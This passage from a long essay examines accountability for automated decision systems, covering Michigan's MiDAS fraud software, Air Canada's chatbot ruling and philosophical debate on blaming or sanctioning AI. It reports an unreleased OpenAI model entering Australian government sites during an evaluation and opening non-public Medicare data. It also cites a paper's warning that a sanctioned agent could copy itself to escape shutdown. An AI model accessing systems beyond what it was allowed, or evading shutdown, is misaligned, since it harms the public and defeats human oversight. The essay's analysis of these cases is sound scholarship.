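The Dutch cabinet's resignation had some of this ritual quality. An election was due two months later, and the ministers stayed on as caretakers until then and for many months afterwards. Rutte's party won, and in January 2022 he formed another cabinet with the same four parties. Some politicians did face greater consequences. Eric Wiebes, who had once been responsible for the tax administration, left the government immediately, and the former social affairs minister Lodewijk Asscher gave up the leadership of the Labour Party.

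A cabinet answers to parliament when it resigns, but the parents needed other things, including an end to the debts and an explanation of why officials had suspected them. Some who asked for their files in 2019 received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. A resignation does not cancel debts or explain the suspicion, and it can make matters worse by removing the person who could have answered the parents.

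The injured want more than money and explanations. Australians have had nearly 1,000 pages from the Royal Commission and more than 400 from the NACC, a fuller account than most victims of government failure receive. De Somerville still called the lack of consequences "grossly disappointing but not surprising". She objects that people whom an inquiry has found to be at fault will lose only their reputations. This is a difficult case for philosophers such as Tigard, who hope that giving reasons can often replace blame. A resignation can meet part of the demand for consequences if the right person resigns and loses something significant by doing so.

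### Who was betrayed, and by whom

Australia's attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, called Robodebt "a betrayal of everyday Australians" in a joint release with Gallagher and Plibersek, *Statement on the NACC’s Operation Myrtleford report*. Her party was in opposition when the scheme began, so she risked little by using the word, but it is accurate for part of what happened. Claimants had entrusted their income and their records to officials who were bound to apply the law. The people who designed the averaging let claimants down through carelessness, but hiding the legal problem was worse. Wilson deceived the Ombudsman, whose job was to protect claimants from this sort of treatment, and the NACC described Withnell's conduct as a breach of public trust. Stout, who holds that betrayal requires disloyalty, could call this betrayal if public servants owe the public loyalty, since both officials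 served their departments' purposes in ways that harmed the public.

None of this depended on the kind of responsibility gap that Matthias and Sparrow feared. Anyone could check the arithmetic by hand, and officials had written advice before the launch that it could produce false debts. Blame was hard to place for years because people concealed what they knew. When the facts came out, the law of evidence hindered punishment.

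The harsh law that Dutch parents faced was an injustice, and the legislators and judges who kept it in force let them down badly, but because it was passed and applied openly, it was not obviously a betrayal. "Betrayal" better describes what happened when the administration went beyond the law by treating people as more suspect because of their nationality, and when managers who had read Palmen's memo left the parents to go on paying. In the Dutch case too, a legal rule, the state's immunity, helped prevent a trial.

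The risk model left a small gap in answerability, because an official could not tell a mother why the system had selected her file. The administration created that gap by choosing to give staff a score without reasons. The model also made the burden fall unfairly on people without Dutch nationality. But families selected at random would still have faced a demand for €9,000 over a missing €100.

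## Michigan's fraud-detection system and its developers

In Australia and the Netherlands, inquiries looked mainly at ministers and officials. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency paid private companies to help design and build a system that found claimants guilty of fraud, often without any person making the decision. Some of those claimants sued the companies as well as the state, so a federal court had to consider whether a company that builds what a government orders can be responsible for the resulting harm.

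The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, decided fraud cases automatically from October 2013 to August 2015. It followed logic trees, which are fixed chains of if-then rules, and involved no machine learning. Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in his December 2020 *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*.

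### From a mismatch to a debt

The dissent in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, a 2023 federal appeal in the Sixth Circuit, gives the fullest account of the process. A case usually began when a former employer objected to a claim, or when the software compared a claimant's benefits with their wages. The wage records covered a whole quarter, so the software divided the total evenly among 13 weeks, much as Robodebt did with fortnights. Khadija Cole's notice listed her wages as $733.45 in every week from 5 April to 28 June 2014. The notice stated an overpayment of $362 a week, or $4,706 in all, and added a penalty of $18,824.

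Before sending such a notice, the software sent a questionnaire that did not contain the word "fraud". It first asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, but the software ignored the answer "No". It then asked why she believed she was entitled to benefits and offered eight answers. If she chose "I needed the money", or said that someone else had filed or certified her claim, the software recorded fraud. Four other answers counted as mistakes, and only "Other" took her out of the automatic process. The software also recorded fraud if she did not reply within 10 days (14 for some people who used paper). The US Department of Labor later found that most of the automatic findings were made because claimants had not replied.

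Fraud requires intent to deceive, which MiDAS could not detect. Having staff make the decision did not help much, because they used the same logic trees. In Kristen Mendyk's file, the software closed each case within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. Employees' names appear beside almost every step in Michelle Davison's file, but the result was the same.

The agency then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times their value, and charged interest at 1 per cent a month. Claimants had 30 days to protest before the agency could take their tax refunds and part of their wages. But MiDAS searched up to six years of old claims and used whatever address was on file, and the post office returned thousands of letters. Michigan's auditor general found that more than 90 per cent of calls to the number on the notices went unanswered.

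Some of the people who sued were partly at fault. Mendyk admitted that she had reported the wrong wages, though she said it was a mistake, and Patti Jo Cahoo admitted deleting emails from the agency. But the difference between carelessness and fraud greatly affected how much a person owed. Cahoo would have owed at most $7,095 without the finding of fraud, which added another $28,380.

According to state evidence, 67,740 fraud findings involved MiDAS. The dissent also cites a review of 22,427 automatic findings in which 93 per cent turned out to involve no fraud, but adds that others have since questioned this figure. The claimants' lawyers argued that at least half of the 67,740, or about 34,000, were wrong. Both estimates could be right, since the larger group seems to include cases that staff had handled.

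The system worked largely as the agency intended. Sharon Moffett-Massey, who became the agency's director in April 2014, testified that apart from a few hiccups "it did what we thought it was to do".

### Bauserman's case against the agency

Grant Bauserman claimed unemployment benefits for about six months after leaving a job at Eaton Aeroquip. In December 2014 the agency accused him of misleading it and told him he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. It reviewed the information he had sent only after that, then declared its findings "null and void" and returned the money. He and two others sued the agency in state court for taking their property without due process, which requires fair notice and a chance to be heard.

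The agency replied that the plaintiffs had sued too late. The Michigan Supreme Court held in 2019 that the six-month time limit ran from the day the agency first took someone's money, so Bauserman and Teddy Broe had sued in time but Karl Williams had not. The agency also argued that claimants had no right to damages because they could already appeal under unemployment law. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the court rejected this argument by four votes to three. People can now recover money when the state violates Michigan's constitution, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or that branch already provides an adequate remedy. Two of the dissenters thought that only the legislature could create such a right.

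The state settled for $20 million three months later, and a judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the State of Michigan's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that about 3,000 people shared the settlement and should get back more than the agency took from them. They were a small fraction of the people the agency had accused. Michigan Public (2022) reported that the settlement excluded anyone who had first lost money before a cut-off date. A separate lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, had already made the agency suspend collection and review its automated findings.

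### Cahoo's case against officials and contractors

Cahoo and four others sued 19 agency employees and three companies in federal court in 2017. They sued under Section 1983, a law that lets people claim damages from anyone who violates their constitutional rights while exercising state authority. By the end of 2020, only a due process claim remained, against five officials and two companies, FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions. FAST had built MiDAS by adapting its own commercial software, and CSG, a consultancy, had advised the agency and managed the project.

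Lawson dismissed three of the officials, who had mostly worked on collecting debts and had not approved the forms. That left Moffett-Massey and Stephen Geskey, the head of policy. Geskey testified that he had advised against the logic trees for fraud and that his superiors had ignored him. Even so, when the Department of Labor objected to automatic decisions in 2015, he drafted the agency's letter defending them.

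Both officials claimed qualified immunity, which protects public servants from damages unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time. The appeals court had refused it in 2019, when the claimants alleged that MiDAS cut off people's benefits without warning. By 2023, the evidence showed that the agency had not cut off ongoing benefits for any of the four remaining claimants. It had taken their money months or years after sending notices that offered an appeal, and no earlier case had clearly established that such notices were inadequate. The majority therefore granted immunity, though it agreed that letting a computer program judge people's intentions made no sense. The dissenting judge argued that the agency harmed the claimants when it declared them guilty, and that they had received only the questionnaire before that.

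Dating the harm from the day the state took the money had saved Bauserman's claim, but here it protected the officials by making the notices look like timely warnings.

The companies had no right to qualified immunity. They first argued that the claimants lacked standing, which requires a sufficient injury that the companies had helped cause. They said that staff had decided most of the cases and that automatic adjudication was a "myth" because the software contained no artificial intelligence. Lawson replied that this missed the point because the logic trees compelled the same results whoever applied them.

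In his *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* (2021), he also refused to rule for the companies without a trial. FAST had argued that it could not be liable because MiDAS was not a "person". He quoted the appeal court's earlier answer that "MiDAS did not create itself." An airline's chatbot more directly raises the question of whether the law should ever treat a system as a person.

FAST mainly argued that it had followed the agency's directions in good faith. Lawson held that good faith can protect a company that relies on the law as it stands, but not one that relies on its client's instructions. Michigan law already required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims, and a computer program was not a representative. FAST had also agreed to help make the system comply with the law. Whether the companies had caused the harm depended on whether they could have foreseen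 it. Lawson found FAST's argument on this point more persuasive than CSG's, because FAST may have had very little control over the agency's policies, but he left the question to a jury.

Muyskens (2024), in *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*, reported that the claimants had settled with the contractors and dropped the case, so no jury decided whether the companies were at fault. The officials with the final say, whose wishes the companies had carried out, escaped liability because the law was unclear.

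### Which choices were the developers'

The court records make it possible to divide up the main decisions, although witnesses disagreed about who wrote the forms.

| Choice | The agency | CSG, the consultancy | FAST, the builder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating silence as fraud | Put it in the logic trees | Advised stressing that agency policy allowed it | Coded it |
| Averaging wages | Adopted it | Recommended it when better evidence was missing | Built it in |
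| Deciding without staff | Chose it | Recommended review by an examiner, but helped write a tender requiring automatic decisions | Built it |
| The unclear questionnaire | Approved it | Recommended clearer wording, but also fewer innocent answers | Agreed to develop the templates; may have helped with the wording |

CSG's record is the most mixed. It wanted claimants to learn how much money was at stake and a person to check the software's recommendations. But an examiner who disagreed with the software would have needed a manager's approval. CSG also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because it seemed too harsh on claimants, though in hindsight those staff were one of the agency's better safeguards.

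People who want to hold developers responsible often argue that they know their systems best and profit from them. FAST knew the code better than anyone, but the agency received the returned letters and the unanswered calls, so it was better placed to see how the code was affecting people. As for profit, Bridge Michigan (2024) describes MiDAS as a $52 million system, while the dissent in Cahoo's case notes that the agency's operating fund grew by $152 million during the system's brief use. Profit is a good reason to make a company share the cost of repairing harm, but it doesn't show the company did wrong.

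A better argument is that FAST could see the problem in its instructions. FAST did not need to know Michigan law to notice that a form asked people whether they had lied, but answering no had no effect. FAST also could not claim, as Matthias's manufacturers might, that a learning machine had behaved in ways it did not expect, because MiDAS applied rules that programmers had entered.

The opposing argument is that the client set the goals and had the legal authority to decide what counted as fraud. If suppliers could refuse any policy they disliked, private companies would have a veto over elected governments. Agencies would also find it easier to blame their suppliers. The argument is persuasive when a policy is harsh but lawful, since a programmer has no special standing to decide how generous unemployment benefits should be. It is much less persuasive when a rule cannot serve its purpose,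 as when software that cannot detect intention issues findings of intentional fraud.

FAST therefore owed claimants an explanation, and it deserves some blame if nobody there objected. CSG deserves more blame for the averaging, which it proposed. The agency deserves the most, because it could have rejected the bad advice and accepted the good. It is harder to say that FAST betrayed the claimants, because it had promised a lawful system to the state and nothing to the claimants, most of whom had probably never heard of it.

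Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that the important judgements are now made during design, so human review of the results comes too late. He wants governments to award contracts only to vendors who can demonstrate limits on what their systems may do. Davison's file supports Santoro's doubts about human review. But in Michigan, procurement was part of the problem, because the tender required software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". A vendor that insisted on human review might have lost the contract. Michigan later passed a law that forbids findings of fraud based only on discrepancies identified by a computer, and no agency can waive that rule in a tender.

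### What European law offers

Cahoo had to turn a complaint about software into a constitutional claim. The European Commission proposed a more direct route in 2022, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output unless the defendant proved otherwise. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. The directive would probably not have covered a system like MiDAS anyway, because it used the definition of AI in the EU's AI Act, which is not meant to include software that only executes rules written by people.

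The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, whether or not the software learns, and an injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. It keeps a narrow "built to specification" defence for component makers who followed the instructions of the manufacturer of the whole product.

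A wrongly refused benefit is not damage under this directive. Article 6 limits compensation to death and personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that people do not use professionally. Recital 24 adds that neither discrimination nor "pure economic loss", which means losing money without injury or property damage, makes a manufacturer liable by itself. Money that an agency withholds or deducts from wages does not count as damaged or destroyed property under Article 6.

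One possible exception is a claimant who developed clinical depression after a false accusation. Personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health, so she might claim for the illness and for earnings lost because of it. She would still have to show that the software lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, which is an awkward standard to apply to a program that calculates benefits. Even if she succeeded, the manufacturer would not owe her the benefit itself, which she would have to seek through an appeal or a claim under some other law, most likely against the state.

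### A developer before parliament

Developers can also be held to account politically, as OpenAI was at an inquiry in Sydney on 6 October 2026. In June, one of its unreleased models had entered Australian government websites during an evaluation and opened non-public statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company learned of this in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly listed address. OpenAI said the model had not accessed any personal health records.

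No Australian body had asked the model to decide anything, so it was not an AI authority like MiDAS, and what it did was closer to trespass than to misuse of authority. For the same reason, OpenAI, unlike FAST, had no government client whose instructions it could cite.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, began by apologizing to a parliamentary committee. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone, and accepted that it should have spoken sooner. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined to attend.

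OpenAI answered for the breach at the hearing, but this did not settle liability, and the government is still considering whether the breach broke Australian law. The hearing also depended on OpenAI reporting itself. Kwon agreed that without the company's email, Services Australia, which runs Medicare and ran Robodebt under an earlier name, might never have discovered the breach. Australia is now considering a law that would make such reports compulsory, and OpenAI told the committee it would welcome one.

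## Air Canada's chatbot and the system as the one to blame

In Michigan, FAST Enterprises argued that it had only done what its client asked. Air Canada seemed to go further in a dispute over a plane ticket, suggesting that its own chatbot was responsible for what it had told a customer. The claim was for only C$880, and an airline is not a public authority, but a tribunal had to consider whether a system could be held responsible for its own statements.

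### A refund the airline did not allow

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said the airline accepted no claims after travel. Moffatt bought tickets there and back, applied for the refund within a week and spent much of the winter emailing the airline. In February an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

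British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024). Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation and found that Moffatt had proved all five elements: Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, its statement was misleading, it had not taken reasonable care to make the statement accurate, Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and Moffatt lost money as a result. The airline objected that the correct rule was on the linked page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should trust one part of its website more than another, or check one against the other.

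Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" is his, and the airline may never have used it. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website and ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

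The airline's argument would have been bad even if the chatbot had been a person. Employers are normally responsible for what their staff tell customers at work, so an airline would also owe the money if a clerk misstated a refund rule.

National Magazine cautioned that small claims courts will probably not set the rules on AI and corporate liability. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so it may have been a language model or only a set of prepared answers, but Rivers did not need to know which to decide the case.

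### If the defendant were a ministry

Suppose a ministry's chatbot tells a widow she has 90 days to claim a funeral grant, but the law gives her 30 and she applies on day 60. Her moral case is at least as strong as Moffatt's, because she could not have gone to a different ministry, but her legal case is weaker. Rivers based the duty of care on the commercial relationship between a company and its customer, which the widow does not have with the ministry. Courts are also reluctant to let an official's mistake, let alone a chatbot's, extend a statutory deadline.

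Suing for damages instead would be difficult in much of Canada. New Brunswick has a statute of which "few have heard", according to Drapeau (2011), then the province's chief justice. It may let the government escape liability for wrongs for which an ordinary citizen would have to pay damages. Drapeau's court held that the statute left no room for a claim of negligent misrepresentation. In *Premakumaran v. Canada* (2006), a couple who said official immigration material had misled them appealed to the Federal Court of Appeal after a lower court dismissed their claim without a trial. The Federal Court of Appeal later overturned a C$67 million award to companies that had built a sawmill relying on the government's promises of timber.

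Joseph Pintarich, an Australian taxpayer, owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest that his accountant had asked it to waive. An official typed details into a computer template, which produced a letter agreeing to accept A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" interest. The official did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich paid the whole sum on the last permitted day, and Primerus, a network of law firms, notes that he had relied on the letter to arrange the finance. The tax office then told him the letter was a mistake and he still owed interest.

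Pintarich lost two to one in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). All three judges agreed that the letter, on a natural reading, settled the whole debt. But the majority held that a decision requires a mental process as well as an outward sign of it. No official had gone through that process, so there was no decision for the tax office to honour. Justice Kerr, who dissented, pointed out that people can make decisions without explicit thought, and even decisions they did not intend. Huggins (2018) says in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* that the case raises the question of whether traditional administrative law still suits a digital government.

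The letter came from a template, without any AI, but the tax office's argument resembles Air Canada's. Each disowned its message, the airline by treating it as someone else's act and the tax office by treating it as no one's. The majority's rule is convenient for a government that automates its letters, because the less its officials think about its promises, the fewer it will have to keep. But the rule could also work against the government, because a benefit suspension that nobody thought about would not be a decision either.

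### Whether a system can give its reasons

Rivers could dismiss the airline's suggestion in a few sentences because the law let him hold the airline liable instead. To decide whether a system could ever be responsible, we have to consider each sense of "responsible" separately. *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes* (Tollon, 2022) does this and concludes that existing AI systems are exempt from responsibility in every sense.

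On answerability, Tollon distinguishes explanations from justifications. An explanation describes how a system reached its output, while a justification appeals to standards outside the system to show that the output was right. He thinks AI can provide only explanations. Netflix, for instance, could tell a viewer that it recommended a series because of what she had watched before, or because of a sponsorship deal. Tigard, who denies that there is a responsibility gap, calls the ability to give such explanations technological answerability. Tollon accepts that these answers may satisfy people, but worries that companies could use them to gloss over ethical problems in their designs.

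Language models have become much better at producing justifications since Tollon wrote. A model that has refused a benefit claim can now write a competent argument for the refusal from the regulations. But the experiments by Turpin and Chen suggest that this argument may have had little to do with the refusal. Rivers's decision, by contrast, includes his arithmetic. Adding up the fares reveals two C$10 errors, both in the airline's favour, so Moffatt seems to have received C$20 too little. We can find the errors because the published calculation is the one that produced the award. The reasons a system states are its real reasons only if they are connected to its output in a similar way.

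Even a system that did this would not be fully answerable. The widow is owed a reply from someone who can reconsider her case or ask for a change in the rule. A chatbot could pass on the ministry's reasons, but the ministry would still have to defend them.

### Whether the act is its own

Tollon associates attributability with admiration and disdain, the fitting responses to what an agent cares about. He argues that AI systems do not care about anything, and that the people who designed and deployed them are the source of any values they seem to have.

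His point about where the values come from is the weaker one. People also get many of their values from others, and those values are still their own. Designers may not share the values a learning system acquires. If Diella learned to favour incumbents, that preference would be its own in a limited sense, because it would explain a pattern in Diella's rankings and might never have been held by anyone else.

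In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List proposes a minimum standard for agency. An agent needs states that represent how things are, states that work as goals, and the ability to act on both. Many AI systems plausibly meet this standard, though a chatbot with prepared answers does not. Toddlers and many animals also meet it, yet we do not admire or despise them the way we do adults. Tollon's point about caring therefore still stands, because a system can have preferences that do not reveal a character.

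### Whether blame can reach it

Tollon admits he gets angry at his phone when it fails. If it crashed just as he was buying running shoes at a discount, his frustration would make sense, but he thinks it would be absurd to want revenge on the phone. Resenting something, unlike being frustrated with it, involves expecting it to understand the complaint. Tollon argues that current AI systems cannot weigh other people's interests or see things from the injured person's perspective, so resenting them is not fitting, though it may be natural.

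Smith and Vickers (2021), in *Statistically responsible artificial intelligences*, draw on Strawson to reach a similar conclusion. They argue that a responsible agent needs the capacities that members of the moral community ordinarily have, such as feeling resentment and gratitude, recognising these as demands for regard, and responding to them. They call a system that imitates human behaviour without any inner life "weak" AI, and argue that it is exempt from blame, as small children are, even if the imitation is perfect. A "strong" AI with real emotions could be responsible, but they thought such systems were a long way off.

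Smith and Vickers argue that weak AI could not change their standard just by becoming very common, even though the standard depends on what is ordinary. They compare this to young children: we would not start blaming three-year-olds for murder if 55 per cent of the world's population were three or younger.

Smith and Vickers have more trouble with the objection that nobody could tell a strong system from a weak one that imitated it well. They answer that we cannot look inside our neighbours either, yet we hold them responsible based on what we observe. But a neighbour who says she is sorry has a body and a life much like ours, which gives us some reason to think she feels what we would feel. A language model has learned from human writing how sorry people talk, so it could produce the same apology with or without the feeling. Smith and Vickers recommend healthy scepticism about whether any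 particular AI is responsible, and the fluency of current models is a reason to be more sceptical.

### What blaming a machine could achieve

In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) ask if it makes sense to blame AI systems, whether or not the systems deserve it. If blame does several useful things, and can still do enough of them when aimed at an AI, we have some reason to blame AI, though other reasons may outweigh it. They consider only systems that meet List's minimum standard. Their main example is a self-driving car that prioritizes getting its passengers home quickly over pedestrians' safety.

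They concede that blame cannot serve retribution here. Being blamed is unpleasant for people, but there is no good reason to think it harms a car. They do not regret losing retribution, because they also deny that harming the guilty is good in itself. This will not satisfy people who feel what Danaher called the retribution gap.

Blame can also change behaviour. A system could register complaints and pass them to a supervisor who reprograms it, or it could learn from them directly. It might respond better than people do, since it would not have weakness of will or blame its critics in return. This is plausible, but the improvement would come from the feedback in the complaint, which doesn't require blame. A calm report that a self-driving car drove too fast past a school would be as useful for correcting it as an angry one.

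Blame has three further functions that depend less on its target. It starts conversations about right and wrong, which people can have with one another even if the car cannot join in. It is also a form of protest, which puts on record that pedestrians deserve better. And it signals what the blamer stands for. If a robot waiter served white customers first, an angry diner would show the others that she rejected racism and supported the people the robot had ignored. Altehenger and Menges point out that we still condemn long-dead slaveholders and Nazis, who cannot hear us.

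That comparison is less helpful than it looks, because the slaveholders were responsible for what they did, even if they are now dead and cannot listen, while the car may never have been responsible for anything. Nobody protests against a landslide, though people may protest against the council that ignored warnings about the hillside. Altehenger and Menges could answer that a car, unlike a landslide, acts on priorities we can object to. That is true, but we can also object to the priorities in a government budget without blaming the document. People protesting need to judge that the priorities are wrong, but they do not obviously need to resent the thing that has them.

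The last function, which they take from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, is managing relationships. Someone whose butler becomes careless about the staff rota may give the job to another employee. Likewise, if a program that plans the rota starts searching for bargains online instead, its users can stop relying on it and order a new one. This is the most convincing of their parallels, but it does not fit an AI authority well. A claimant cannot end her relationship with the system that decides her benefit, because only the ministry can replace that system.

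### Blame that shelters people

Blaming a machine may also distract attention from the people behind it. Altehenger and Menges accept this worry as valid and give three replies. The reason to blame an AI may be outweighed in a particular case. Sometimes no person is at fault, so blaming the AI shelters nobody. And sometimes the culprit is absent, while the victim needs immediate support from someone willing to condemn what has just happened.

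The third reply depends on who is speaking. Suppose a benefits system has wrongly rejected a woman's claim. If another claimant in the queue calls the machine a disgrace, he comforts her without shielding anyone from blame. If the official behind the counter says it, he may be sincere, but he is also excusing his department. If the minister says it, he is blaming something that cannot contradict him and that he could have switched off. The second reply is weak so far in government cases, since the investigations in Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan all found human choices behind most of the harm. It takes experiments to find out whether the public blames officials less when a machine shares the blame.

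### The comparison with corporations

A defender of blaming AI could point out that Air Canada isn't human either. Rivers held the company liable for its chatbot's output, and that part of his decision was unsurprising. We blame companies as well as suing them. Smith and Vickers note that many people blame BP itself for its oil spill, not merely its executives. They discuss the philosopher Deborah Tollefsen's argument that a group can be morally responsible because it gathers more information than any member has, deliberates as a group, and can respond to moral criticism.

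List extends the parallel to AI. He sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not be a moral agent with the necessary knowledge and control, even if existing systems are not, because being made of electronics does not in itself rule this out. He adds that such a system might need assets or insurance so that it or its legal representatives could pay fines and compensation.

Smith and Vickers reply that Tollefsen's argument does not cover current AI, which has no will and cannot appreciate moral considerations. But their insistence on emotions makes corporations a slightly awkward case for them, since it is unclear whether a company feels anything that its members do not.

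A simpler difference is that a corporation has people in it. When customers blame Air Canada, its managers read the complaints, some may be embarrassed, and one can have the chatbot corrected. A fine costs the shareholders money, and they can replace the directors. Altehenger and Menges deny that it matters whether the target of blame is made up of people, because we also revise our relationships with pets that misbehave. But when a dog bites a visitor, we restrain the dog and hold its owner accountable.

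The corporate model does not suit ministries especially well either. A fined ministry pays with public money, so the people it has wronged help pay the fine. This is one reason to name a minister who must answer in person, and blaming the ministry's software cannot replace that.

### Retraining, shutdown and insurance

Even if blame has no effect on a system, its owners or a court can still sanction it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes four uses of sanctions on AI: they can deter other systems, satisfy people's wish for retribution, remove a faulty system, or reform one.

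Retraining can reform the system, perhaps more reliably than prison reforms people. But punishment is supposed to reform offenders by giving them a reason to change, whereas retraining changes the system's dispositions directly, as a mechanic adjusts a car's brakes.

Shutting down a dangerous system removes it only if there are no other copies. Leibo and colleagues warn that a sanctioned AI agent could copy itself and acquire new credentials, like a company that closes to escape its debts and reopens under another name. Shutdown deters other systems only if they can recognise the threat and act to avoid it. Leibo and colleagues also cite Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's argument that sanctions could deter AIs with property rights, because those AIs would have something to lose. Granting such rights could be useful for a system with no owner, but it seems unnecessarily indirect for a ministry's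 system, because the officials who run it already have jobs and reputations to lose.

Insurance pays the victims, which neither retraining nor shutdown does. Leibo and colleagues propose a "digital peculium", which would require an AI to have registered capital or insurance to cover the harm it might cause. The name comes from the fund that a Roman slave owner could give a slave to trade with. That fund also capped what the owner owed, and a modern version could do the same. Suppose a ministry's benefits system wrongly suspends 10,000 claims, costing each family £400, or £4 million in total. If the fund holds £1 million and liability ends there, each family gets £100 and bears the other £300 itself. Without the cap, the ministry would owe the remaining £3 million, and the fund would only get the first £1 million to families faster.

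None of these measures is clearly a punishment. Punishment usually means a hardship that an authority imposes on an offender for an offence, partly to condemn that offence. Retraining involves no obvious hardship for the system, and shutdown may take away nothing that it values. The cost of insurance falls on whoever pays the premiums. Shutdown might be a punishment for a future system that could suffer, as Sparrow allowed.

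### Electronic persons

The law may have to treat an AI system as a person if the system is to own a fund or be ordered by a court to pay. In a February 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider, as one long-term option, making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for repairing any damage they caused. More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics objected in a 2018 open letter, and the Commission never proposed such a status. The Parliament later changed direction, and its October 2020 recommendations on liability started from the position that AI systems have no legal personality.

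Leibo and colleagues see personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies can separate and recombine for practical purposes, and they think such debates go wrong by treating it as all or nothing. Property law can similarly let someone use land without being allowed to sell it. An AI system could therefore have a duty to pay compensation without a right to vote, and nobody would have to decide whether it was conscious. It would need what they call an address, a stable identity through which others can find it and hold it to its duties.

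Their best precedent comes from maritime law. A ship can do great damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, so the law allows claimants to sue the ship itself. If nobody appears to defend it, a court can seize the ship and sell it to pay them. Legal personhood can also consist mainly of protections rather than liabilities, as it does for the Whanganui River. New Zealand made the river a legal person in 2017 to recognise the local Māori people's relationship with it as an ancestor and their duty to care for it.

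They worry most about an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it causes harm, there may be nobody to sue. They considered requiring every AI to have a responsible human or corporate sponsor, but rejected this as insufficient because sponsors can die, disappear, or argue that they could not foresee what the system did. The first two problems are real, but lawmakers can solve the third by making sponsors pay whether or not they could foresee the harm.

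A public authority's system does not have the first two problems, because the state remains when ministers leave office and everyone knows where to find it. Leibo and colleagues mention Albania's virtual minister, Diella, as a sign that people expect AI to be free of the interests that corrupt officials. Diella has no legal status, which helps the losing bidder in the laundry contract. If Diella were a legal person with a limited fund, the government could tell the bidder to sue Diella instead. The law could prevent this by making the state liable as well, but then the bidder would gain little from Diella's personhood, since the state can set up a compensation fund without making Diella a legal person.

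Several American states have ruled out AI personhood in advance. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws reflect a broader opposition to legal personhood for nonhumans, and also exclude animals and parts of the natural environment. Utah's law excludes bodies of water, the weather and astronomical objects. The laws prevent a company or agency from presenting its software as a separate person, but they do not settle who has to pay for harm the software causes.

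California has dealt with Air Canada's argument more directly. Since January 2026, it has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from claiming in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that something else caused the harm or that they could not have foreseen it.

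## Experiments on blame and betrayal

Many people blame machines, whatever philosophers conclude about doing so. Psychologists and economists have run experiments to find out how many people do, what they feel, and who else escapes blame as a result. The experiments cannot settle whether those feelings are fitting. But a government that wants to put a machine in charge of people's money needs to know how they are likely to react, and the public needs to know whether officials will find it easier to avoid blame.

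### The price of possible betrayal

Someone who refuses to trust a stranger may only be cautious, because strangers sometimes cheat. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, tested whether people mind being cheated more than losing the same money through bad luck. They divided 145 students in Boston among three games with the same stakes.

In the trust game, the first player could take a sure $10 for each player or let the second player decide. The second player could then choose $15 for each of them, or take $22 and leave the first player $8. The second game offered both players the same payments, but if the first player turned down the sure $10, a marble drawn from a bowl decided between them. The third game kept this lottery, but there was no second player.

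Each first player stated the lowest chance of getting $15 at which he would give up the sure $10. The real chance was about 29 per cent in every game, because that was the share of second players who chose the fair split, but the first players did not know this. Those whose stated minimum was no higher than the real chance took the gamble, and the rest got $10. Players had no reason to exaggerate, because doing so could not change the real chance.

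Someone who cares only about the average payment should accept any chance p above the point where the two options are worth the same:

15p + 8(1 − p) = 10, so 7p = 2 and p = 2/7, or about 0.29.

The average threshold was 0.32 when a draw of marbles determined the outcome for two players and 0.37 when it determined the outcome for one. When a person decided, the threshold was 0.54, meaning that the students required better odds to take the same gamble.

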